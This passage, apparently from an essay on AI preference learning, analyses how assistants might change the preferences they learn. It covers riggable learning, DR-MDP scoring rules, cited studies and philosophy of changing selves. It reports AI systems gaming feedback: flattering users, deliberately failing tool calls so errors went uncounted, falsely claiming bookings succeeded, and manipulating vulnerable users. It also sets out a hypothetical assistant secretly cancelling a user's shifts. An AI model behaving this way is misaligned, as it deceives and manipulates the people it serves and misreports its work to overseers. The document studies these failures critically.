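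They compared ordinary and counterfactual agents in a small grid. Money for the banker lies one step north of the start, and a stethoscope for the doctor lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Collecting the money adds 10 to the reward under $R_B$, collecting the stethoscope adds 1 under $R_D$, and every step subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two reward functions equal weight. The counterfactual agents' default policy is to walk to the mother, so for them the correct reward function is the one she would name. The table shows the agents' rewards after training, and the true reward of each ordinary agent is also based on the mother's answer.

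| What the agent knows | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
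| The parents agree | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent in the top row takes four extra steps to ask the mother a question, even though it can already predict her answer. It does this because its learning process counts only answers the agent has received. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent's expected reward is higher if it doesn't ask them. Half of its reward function then still assigns value to money, so it expects ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The money is worth nothing under the correct function, so the agent's actual reward is −0.1, the cost of the step.

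If the answers are independent, the agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and then it collects the wrong thing and ends up with −0.3. This result assumes that the mother is right. If the designers had chosen the father as the authority, the agent's 5.2 would have been real. The experiment does show that an influenceable agent will choose its informant for convenience.

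The counterfactual method has serious practical difficulties. The designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in a way the machine can use. For Ana, the natural default would be for the assistant to leave her alone. Once it has started to change her life, it can't observe what she would have wanted under that default and has to predict it. The method also removes only the reward for changing her, so the assistant loses nothing if it changes her by accident, unless the reward function counts that as a harm.

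Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". But people have good reasons to want such a process. Ana should be able to tell the assistant in March that it misunderstood her in January. If her correction changes the assistant's goal, though, the assistant gains by influencing whether she makes one, for example by raising the subject when she is tired and would love an evening off. If she couldn't correct it, she would be stuck with its mistakes. Letting her correct it seems clearly more important than removing this incentive, provided that the assistant has little power over when and how she does so. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to modify.

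*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a different compromise, which allows some influence but limits it. The designers compare how a person's preferences are expected to develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy. They then limit the difference the system may make, both in a single step and in total. This would leave Ana free to correct the assistant. But limiting the size of a change doesn't control its direction, so the assistant could still make her easier to satisfy within those limits.

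### Which tests the assistant would choose for Ana

Suppose that free evenings are worth 9 to Ana if she wants leisure and 0 if she wants to work. The best bakery job the assistant can find is worth 4 if she wants to work and 0 if she wants leisure. The assistant starts out thinking the two preferences are equally likely, makes her pay unconditional and watches what she does. Like the child, it treats the result as final. If she stops working, it concludes that she wants leisure and frees her evenings. If she continues, it finds her the bakery job.

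It can run this test straight away, or first try either the month of bonuses from the earlier calculation or a month of more varied baking. The bonuses have a 20 per cent chance of removing her interest in the work if she has one. The varied baking has a 20 per cent chance of giving her an interest if she has none, a figure made up to match. The other probabilities are the same as before.

| Test | Chance that she stops | Score the assistant expects | Value to Ana, by what she wanted beforehand |
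|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pay | 45% | 6.25 | 5.40 |
| A month of bonuses, then unconditional pay | 52% | 6.60 | 5.12 |
| A month of varied baking, then unconditional pay | 38% | 5.90 | 4.77 |

The assistant chooses the bonuses because they are the most likely to make her stop. It would choose them even if they also made her worse off by 0.3 regardless of what she wanted, since 6.30 is more than 6.25. Theorem 7 describes this sacrifice. The assistant avoids the varied baking because that might make her care more about something it can't easily provide.

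The assistant might also avoid testing her at all. Suppose she has told her friends that she loves baking, so the assistant is sure that she would keep working if tested. If it gives both goals equal weight until it has tested her, as the agents in the grid do, it values freeing her evenings without a test at ½ × 9 = 4.5. If it tested her, it would conclude that she wants to work, and it could then score only 4. It therefore cancels her shifts without a test, which is worth 0 to her. With these numbers, it tests her only if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she would stop working.

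It could also repeat the test until it gets the answer it prefers. Suppose her responses are independent given what she values, and it concludes that she wants leisure as soon as she stops once. The chance that she stops at least once is about 63 per cent over three tests, compared with 45 per cent for one. Even if she values the work, the chance over three tests is 27 per cent.

A better learning rule removes these incentives. Suppose the assistant tries to learn what Ana wanted before any test, and correctly allows for the effect of the bonuses. On average, its probability that she valued the work is 0.5 after either test, so it can't push its conclusion towards leisure. It prefers the test without bonuses, because bonuses make her response less informative and lower its expected score from 5.40 to 5.12. Repeating the test doesn't help either, because the assistant allows for the fact that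 someone who loves her work will still stop now and then.

Accurately estimating what Ana wants now wouldn't be enough. If the assistant tries to learn what she wants at the end of the test, the average probability it assigns to her valuing the work is 0.5 without the bonuses and 0.4 with them. The process is riggable even though the assistant makes no error, because it can change what she wants and then estimate the new preference correctly.

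An assistance game avoids the problem by assumption, because the human's reward function is fixed from the start and the assistant can only find out what it is. The assistant then gains nothing from trying to change it. That is a real advantage of the approach, but it depends on treating Ana's values as a fact that no action can alter, and the experiments on rewards give good reason to doubt this. (Dynamic-reward MDPs, or DR-MDPs, drop the assumption.)

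### Systems that learned to get better ratings

The agents in the grid can work out in advance how their actions will affect what they learn. Something similar can happen in a trained system without any planning, because training makes whatever behavior raised the system's score more frequent. If the score comes from users, the system may learn to get better ratings without serving users better. This can happen even if what people want doesn't change.

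The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in a small trial liked it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

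This shows that a system trained partly on approval can get approval in ways its developer considers harmful. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also did not report measuring whether the flattery changed what anyone wanted.

A randomised trial at Meta isolates the cause better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users leave on about one message in a thousand. They randomly assigned real users to an ordinary version or one of two trained versions. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its responses, up from 0.72 per cent, and sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who hadn't finished.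 People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

People were randomly assigned to versions, so the training caused the extra hearts, but these show only that people clicked more often. The loss of follow-up questions is a bad sign for a value learner, because asking is the least intrusive way to find out what someone wants, and here a reward based on people's reactions discouraged it.

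Composer, a coding agent made by the company Cursor, comes closer to learning while it works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. At first, the company threw out any example in which Composer called a tool with an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

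This is a real-world counterpart to the agents in the grid, which decide whether to ask based on how the answer will affect their score. Composer's behaviour affected which of its failures counted, though, while the grid agents' behaviour affected which goal they ended up with. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a system learns from real users, because people who are trying to get something done will object. Each attempt then exposes a flaw that can be fixed. This argument is good when the system writes code that doesn't run, but much weaker when it changes preferences, because someone who has come to want what the system provides has no reason to complain. If the assistant's bonuses had put Ana off baking, she might well rate it highly because she enjoyed having her evenings free.

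People may also approve of responses that weaken their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude to find those that could distort users' beliefs, or lead users to hand over their value judgements or act against their values. The most common severe cases involved distorted beliefs, and these occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

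A system trained on those ratings could therefore learn to produce more such conversations. But the study is observational and mostly measures the potential for harm. Some users did regret sending messages that the assistant had written for them, which suggests that they had acted against their values but doesn't show that their values had changed. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a genuine wish to defer to the assistant.

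### Changed decisions and changed preferences

Experiments with simulated people can go further, because researchers can let a system do harm and see what happens. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One task was to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

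That question is close to what Ana's assistant would do. The model couldn't give users the trip they wanted, so it earned better ratings by getting them to want something else. When the researchers used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the discouragement became more common. The discouragement is also harder to detect than the lying, because a friend might ask the same question with good intentions.

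In another task, simulated users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying a drug. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It moved them into circumstances where they would judge it more favourably. Williams and colleagues built the pleasant experience into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic. The result shows that a model can learn to exploit such an opportunity if one exists, but not how common these opportunities are.

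The model could also pick out the people on whom this worked. In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Ana's assistant might describe her cancelled shifts as a much-needed rest, so reading its explanations might not reveal the problem. Such explanations don't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they can't establish that it intended to manipulate anyone.

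These experiments had no real users. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes two studies of conversations with people. In one, Sabour and colleagues gave chatbots hidden objectives, and the chatbots steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told how. In the other, chatbots pursuing hidden aims measurably changed people's beliefs, at least for a short time. These results show that AI systems can change real people's beliefs and decisions. But the researchers supplied the hidden aims in the last two studies, so those studies are not evidence that a system will develop such an aim because its score depends on people's reactions.

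The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that training on human feedback may reward manipulation. It adds that training a model directly on whether it convinced people can make it more persuasive. It finds only limited evidence on how large the effects of growing manipulative abilities will be.

The clearest demonstration of changed preferences is an older simulation of a recommender system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so the system could get more engagement from them. One version of the system maximised long-run engagement, while a "myopic" version considered only the next choice. A third also maximised long-run engagement, but received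 extra reward for recommendations that suited both the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes | Value by tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with the extra reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

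The long-run system got the most engagement by moving users toward a single taste. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. A company that tracked only engagement would have considered it the best of the three systems.

Here the preferences themselves changed, and the researchers could measure the change because they had created the preferences. They designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing people's tastes, and they caution that real users may behave differently. The experiment therefore confirms that a trained system will exploit such an opportunity, but it does not show that real recommenders have reshaped anyone's tastes in this way.

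None of these systems altered a real person's circumstances to learn what that person values for its own sake, and no published study seems to describe one that did. To show that a system had done this, researchers would need a control group and a measure of what people valued beforehand, as with the bonuses. Such an experiment would be hard to justify.

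## Which preferences should judge a probe that changed the person

Suppose an assistant did run such an experiment on Ana. It secretly cancels her shifts for two months, replaces her lost pay and watches whether she tries to get the shifts back. She misses the bakery at first, but by the end she no longer cares about it and is glad to have her evenings free. When the assistant tells her what it did, she thanks it. If it had asked her beforehand, she would have refused, because she loved the work.

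Her thanks seem to count for something, since it is her life. But the probe changed the preferences she now judges it by, so it helped produce her approval. This leaves open whether her new preferences can justify the probe that gave them to her. She might still resent the secrecy, but that is a separate complaint.

### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), allows the person's reward function to change. It consists of

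$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle,$$

where *S* is the set of states the world can be in, *A* the set of actions open to the AI, and Θ the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and $R_\theta$ gives their evaluations in that state. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of what happens next to both the world and the person, so an action can change either.

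A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of $R_\theta$ over all *H* steps, including steps where the person no longer holds that view. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Ana's case is ambiguous because the best policy by her earlier view keeps her at the bakery and the best one by her later view doesn't.

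The designers would have to decide which of her views to use when scoring each step, even if they treated her preferences as one more fact about the world and used a single reward function that depends on them.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it stops, he returns to his original views. The table shows what he thinks of each action from each point of view.

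| Bob's view | The system leaves him alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers score each step by the view Bob holds at the time, a rule called real-time reward. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original views, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, influencing him scores 0 in total and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to influence him every time. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this rule, because they are trained to maximise total clicks and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

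Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, predictable transitions and an irreversible change. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than any policy could make it without the change, real-time scoring favours the change over a long enough horizon, because any temporary loss of reward becomes negligible. In Ana's case, thirty years of free evenings would far outweigh her unhappy weeks.

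A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can make other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait gets attention immediately but later makes users distrust the recommendations, so optimizing only one step ahead favors clickbait more than optimizing over a longer horizon does.

Real-time scoring also requires comparing how good things are for a person at different times, which can't be done from choices alone. Suppose that before the probe, a shift was worth €30 more to Ana than an evening at home, leaving pay aside, and that now it is worth €30 less. If an evening at home is worth 0 both times, she has gone from 30 at work to 0 at home, so the probe made her worse off. If a shift is worth 0 both times, she has gone from 0 at work to 30 at home, so the probe made her better off. Both accounts fit everything she does, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes a choice.

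Real-time scoring can favor acting against a person's preference even when they never change their mind about what the AI should do. In another of the paper's examples, someone initially rates inaction 5 and influence 0. After being influenced, they rate inaction 25 and influence 20. They prefer inaction both times, but over three steps the best policy under this scoring influences them twice and then stops, for a total of 45, compared with 15 for leaving them alone. It scores higher only because the person rates both options higher after being influenced.

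Scoring every step by Bob's initial view avoids such comparisons. If he starts with his original views, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to draw him back in if he loses interest. This is called reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again later might not help, because he may express the same view the system has kept him in.

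Scoring by a person's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that maximised his initial reward would push him into writing poetry, and he would then dislike his life at every step.

### Eight ways to keep score

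The paper compares eight objectives. The table shows what each would do to the would-be poet and to Bob, if Bob starts with his original views and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Whose view it counts | Bob | The poet | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current view at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Permits unwanted influence if the changed person gives high enough scores |
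| Final reward | The view they hold at the end | Converts him | Pushes him to write | Permits almost any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The view they start with | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Locks in the starting view, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The views they would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Can permit unwanted influence, and gives up on improving those views |
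| Constrained real-time reward | Their current view, provided the AI doesn't alter how their views develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids nearly everything |
| Myopic reward | Their current view, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Permits influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers consider correct | Depends on the view | Depends on the view | Someone has to choose the view, and influence away from it is still possible |
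| ParetoUD | Every view they could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids nearly everything |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone, and both rarely permit intervention at all. In the paper's five worked examples, the constrained objective always recommends inaction or the ordinary default, and ParetoUD does so in four.

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", is the most interesting of the eight. A policy π passes the first part of the test if

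$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on by one view without doing worse by another. The rule doesn't forbid all influence. If someone is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and agrees from every point of view that staying stuck is worst, the system may encourage either career. Nor does the rule require anyone to compare the strength of a person's feelings at different times.

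ParetoUD would have stopped the probe on Ana, since by her earlier view it was worse than doing nothing. But it could also stop the assistant from helping her, because it rejects a plan that is worse than doing nothing by any view that some policy could produce, including views the assistant never intends to produce. If the assistant could make Ana hate baking, then an Ana who hates baking can veto its plan to find her a better bakery. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to do less for Ana as its power to change her grows.

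*Constructive Alignment* also criticises ParetoUD as too conservative, and argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Its alternative includes "reflective endorsement", which limits how dissatisfied a person may be when they look back from their final preferences. Ana is not dissatisfied at all, so the probe passes this test. Only the proposal's other safeguards, such as its cap on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, could rule the probe out.

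### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any formula of this kind could settle which preferences should count. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's table, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories.

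Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. If they are right about both, a rule that looks only at the states, rewards and transitions must misjudge one case, because it can't tell the two apart. Someone could instead hold that both interventions are wrong, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left alone, but that is also a moral judgement that can't be derived from the states, rewards and transitions.

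If the model included the facts that Bob's new beliefs were false and Diana's energy was real, a rule could in principle treat the two cases differently. But the model's designers would first have to judge which changes are legitimate, deciding that false beliefs discredit a preference and that fatigue does too. Someone would then have to recognise every case of each.

A different version of Ana's story could also give the same numbers. Suppose she had been exhausted for years and a friend persuaded her to take two months off. She might lose interest in the bakery in the same way and be just as glad to have her evenings free. Hardly anyone would say her friend had wronged her.

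### The case for the earlier self

The best reason to judge the probe by Ana's earlier preferences is that the probe can't have produced them. If her later approval could justify the probe, an assistant could justify almost anything it did to her by also making her like it. Her earlier view was also the only one she had when the assistant decided to run the probe.

But people's earlier wishes don't always keep their authority. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* discusses the puzzle of a desire that is fulfilled only after the person has lost it. Suppose that in January Ana wanted to be baking in June, but when June comes she no longer wants to. It is far from obvious that she is worse off if she doesn't bake.

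Parfit (1973) offers a reason why earlier wishes lose their force. He argues that the links between a person at different times include direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and that these come in degrees. Where the connections are weak, past commitments bind less, because the later self is in some ways like another person. After two months Ana has nearly all her memories and most of her plans, so her earlier objection should keep most of its force, though it might not after thirty years.

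This is a problem for probes, because one that changed Ana profoundly would weaken her connection to the woman who objected, and so weaken the objection. A defender of the earlier self can answer that if the later Ana is like another person, the assistant has taken something from one person to benefit another. But Parfit himself thinks that if the unity of a life is less deep than people suppose, the boundary between lives matters less too, which supports adding up benefits and burdens regardless of who has them.

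Giving the earlier self permanent control would also be bad for Ana now, because the assistant would have to steer her back towards a job she no longer wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that in its model, stronger anchoring to people's past preferences consistently lowered the population's utility, and it suggests that AI systems should quickly update their picture of what people value. That is sensible advice about how to treat Ana from today, but it doesn't show that the probe was acceptable, because an assistant that updates quickly will accept a preference it created as readily as any other.

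Her earlier preferences can therefore be a reason not to run the probe, even if they don't determine what the assistant does for her afterwards. *Remaining True to Ourselves* similarly allows that past values can be relevant to someone's present interests, but denies that either the past or the present perspective has sole authority.

### The case for the later self

The later Ana has to live with the result, and unlike her earlier self, she knows what both lives are like. *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a future self has a right to an "open present", in which she can pursue her own principles. On this view, the earlier Ana had no right to commit her to the bakery forever. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, partly agrees with Parfit that reasons people will have in the future can matter now. For example, it makes sense for Ana to save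 for old age even if she doesn't yet care about being comfortable at 80.

But Ana will be old whether or not she saves, while her indifference to the bakery exists only because of the probe. The assistant can plan for future preferences that will arise anyway, but it can't base a decision on preferences that depend on that decision.

Philosophers have examined this problem in the debate on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses a worry that Paul and Sunstein raised about this test. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, they may approve of it only because their values have changed. A blog post of the same name gives the example of a government that nudges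 someone into adopting a child. The new parent will be glad, but the government has given them new ends when it was supposed to help them pursue their own.

The same test would also have approved of leaving Ana alone. She would have gone on loving the bakery and been glad that nobody had interfered. Since she would approve of whichever option the assistant took, her approval can't be a reason to have taken one of them. (The final-reward objective does choose between them, but only by comparing how strongly the two possible Anas would approve.)

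A person can also be glad of what followed from a decision without thinking the decision was right. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses to the value of parenthood because they are glad their children exist. If Ana met her partner on one of her free evenings, she would be glad of the events that led to it, but the assistant could still have been wrong to cancel her shifts.

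Later approval is better evidence when the person has learned something. Perhaps Ana always wanted rest more than work but had never had enough rest to notice. In that case, the probe corrected a mistake, and her later view is better informed. The assistant would need some sign of this beyond her thanks, such as complaints about being tired from before the probe.

Regret is more informative than approval. The probe pushed Ana towards liking her evenings, so we would expect her to like them. If she still objected, the assistant would have strong evidence that it had done wrong, because she would object under both her old preferences and her new ones.

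### Requiring both to agree

Each self can object to the other's verdict, so the natural compromise is to require both to approve, a test that Ana's probe fails. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew proposes such a test for nudges, in which people should agree, both before and after, that the nudge was beneficial. They say the first part of ParetoUD generalises Pettigrew's test. Requiring both approvals lets the earlier self veto a change that would manufacture its own approval, while the later self's veto keeps the earlier self from locking in its preferences.

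Pettigrew's version is less strict than it sounds, because each self can give some weight in her verdict to what she values at other times. Before the probe, Ana might love baking but also care whether a future Ana who preferred her evenings to baking would be happy. She could then agree to a change that went against her present tastes.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew goes further and suggests that someone facing such a decision should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values. In his wider theory, the person takes a weighted average of those selves' values. If Ana's earlier self loses 30 from each evening away from the bakery and her later self gains 30, and the two scales are comparable, the result depends on which self has more weight.

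Carroll and colleagues consider this real progress, but they still see difficulties in choosing the weights when someone faces a series of decisions. For example, reassessing the weights at each decision could lead to inconsistent plans. Letting an assistant choose the weights would also be dangerous. Even a rule that seems fair, such as weighting each self by how long it lasts, would justify any permanent change. The later Ana may live for forty years, so her preferences would outweigh those of the Ana who objected, who lasted only until the probe changed her.

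Requiring both selves to agree avoids this problem, but it can block changes most people would call good. Someone with a severe addiction may reject treatment and later be grateful for it. A doctor might reasonably give the later view more weight because addiction affects judgement. Ana's love of baking was not an illness, so the assistant has no similar reason to discount it.

### Judging how the preference changed

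Another approach is to ask how the person came to have the preference. This explains why it matters whether Ana lost interest because of a friend's advice or because of secret cancellations, even if she ends up wanting the same thing either way.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which form when people unintentionally adjust what they want to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's lack of interest isn't a good reason to keep the grapes out of reach. Ana may likewise have stopped wanting her shifts because she couldn't get them back and this was easier than continuing to miss them.

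Elster distinguishes sour grapes from learning partly by whether the preference reverses when the option returns. The assistant could therefore offer Ana her old shifts, with the same colleagues and pay. If she wants them again, her indifference was probably sour grapes. If she refuses, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have learned that she likes her evenings, or she may have lost an interest she would otherwise have kept, as some people do after a reward ends.

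Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) discusses people whose circumstances have taught them to expect little. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than the men and didn't think this was wrong. Nussbaum argues that such contentment can't show that an arrangement is just, and proposes a list of capabilities that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them. A probe that left Ana unable to find work would fail this standard, however cheerful she was about it. The standard gives little guidance on whether she should prefer baking or free evenings, since a decent life could include either.

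Adapting to circumstances can be sensible, as when a runner who injures her knee comes to love swimming. Ana's case is different because the assistant took the option away and could have left it alone, so it can't fairly cite her adjustment as proof that the loss did no harm.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists broader conditions for trusting preferences that an AI system has helped shape. People need meaningful options, an understanding of the relevant consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the ability to revise their ends, and a say in how the system is governed. The secret probe fails at least the first three, because Ana lost the option of working, didn't know why, and couldn't refuse something she hadn't heard of. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, depending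 on what caused them. For example, a later judgement may deserve more weight if the person has thought through all the information, but a preference that hasn't settled may call for more questions first.

The main objection to judging the process is that a probe could also change how the person judges it. If the assistant made Ana more relaxed about secret experiments, she might approve of both her new life and how it came about. DR-MDPs don't solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent what people think about changes in their own reward functions, and suggest extending it to do so.

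The best answer is to ask the earlier Ana about the process and let the later Ana decide what to do with the result. Before the probe, she doesn't know whether she will want to go back to the bakery, but she can say whether she is willing to find out and whether she accepts the risk of losing interest in something she loves. Approval after the probe comes too late to give her that choice. Asking for consent beforehand also avoids most of the rigidity of ParetoUD, because she can agree to a process without agreeing in advance to everything she might come to want.

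On this view, the assistant wronged Ana when it cancelled her shifts, and her thanks don't change that. It should still help her enjoy her evenings, because that is what she wants now, but if her old shifts are available, it should tell her. Suppose it had instead openly offered her two months of paid leave, kept her job open and warned her that she might not want to return. If she had accepted, it would be up to her to judge the same change in what she wants.

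## Ways to learn the same thing with less interference

Even if the assistant offers Ana two months' paid leave openly, the leave is a large change and could make her lose interest in baking. The assistant might learn as much from a conversation, from something that has already happened to her, or from one evening off. It might also help her without finding out why she works.

### Asking about situations that never happen

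The assistant can ask Ana whether she would keep her shifts if she were paid either way. It can also ask about things it could never safely bring about, such as permanently losing her trade, because she only has to imagine them.

It still has to choose which situations to ask about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for this called ReQueST, which works in three steps:

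1. It learns a model of how the world behaves from records of past actions and their results.
2. It uses the model to generate imaginary courses of events, and the person labels each event good, neutral or unsafe.
3. It trains several neural networks to predict the labels. Once the predictions settle, an agent plans its behaviour using the rewards they imply.

The method picks each imaginary course of events τ by solving

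$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where *J*(τ) measures how useful the person's judgement would be, *p*(τ) is how likely the events are according to the world model, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is 0, the events may make no sense to the person. If it is very high, the method asks only about ordinary days.

Ideally, *J* would be the value of information, but that is too hard to compute, so the method uses four substitutes. It looks for events on which the networks' ratings differ, events they rate highest, events they rate lowest, and events unlike any the person has judged before. The highest-rated events are especially useful for Ana. If the assistant wrongly predicts that she would love to have every evening free, it will describe that to her, and she can correct it before it changes her shifts.

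In a simulated navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Methods adapted from earlier work didn't learn to recognise any, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. But the users were simulated too, so although the experiment shows that the method's questions are informative, it doesn't show that people can answer them. Reddy and colleagues also built their world model by having an agent act at random, which in Ana's life would mean a long series of pointless changes. They suggest using safe demonstrations by an expert instead. The assistant could likewise learn how employers and landlords behave from ordinary records.

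Language models can put such questions into everyday words. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains one to ask clarifying questions by penalising ineffective ones. GPT-4 generated the conversations for its experiments, and the paper acknowledges that real people could respond somewhat differently. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a comparison system that asks one question at a time, often with a scale from 1 to 5, about how someone wants information presented. Ana could easily say how much detail she likes in an explanation, but she would find it much harder to say whether she would miss the bakery.

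### How far answers depart from choices

People often say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two on average. A few studies with very large gaps can raise such an average, so the typical gap may be smaller.

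Suppose Ana says bakery work is worth €30 a shift to her apart from the pay, and a warehouse offers €20 a shift more than a new bakery would. If the assistant takes her at her word, it recommends the bakery. If the true figure is €15, she would be better off in the warehouse. Overstatement matters less if the assistant only needs to know whether she values the work at all, since €15 is still more than zero. However, studies of how much people overstate a value don't show how often someone with no interest in an activity claims to have some.

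Her answer can be useful even if it is fairly unreliable. Suppose the probability that she says she would keep working is 0.95 if she values the work and 0.35 if she doesn't. The assistant would then choose the right job with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80, so the question is worth 3.0. The original probe was worth 3.5, so on these made-up figures it would be better than the question only if the loss it caused her was less than 0.5.

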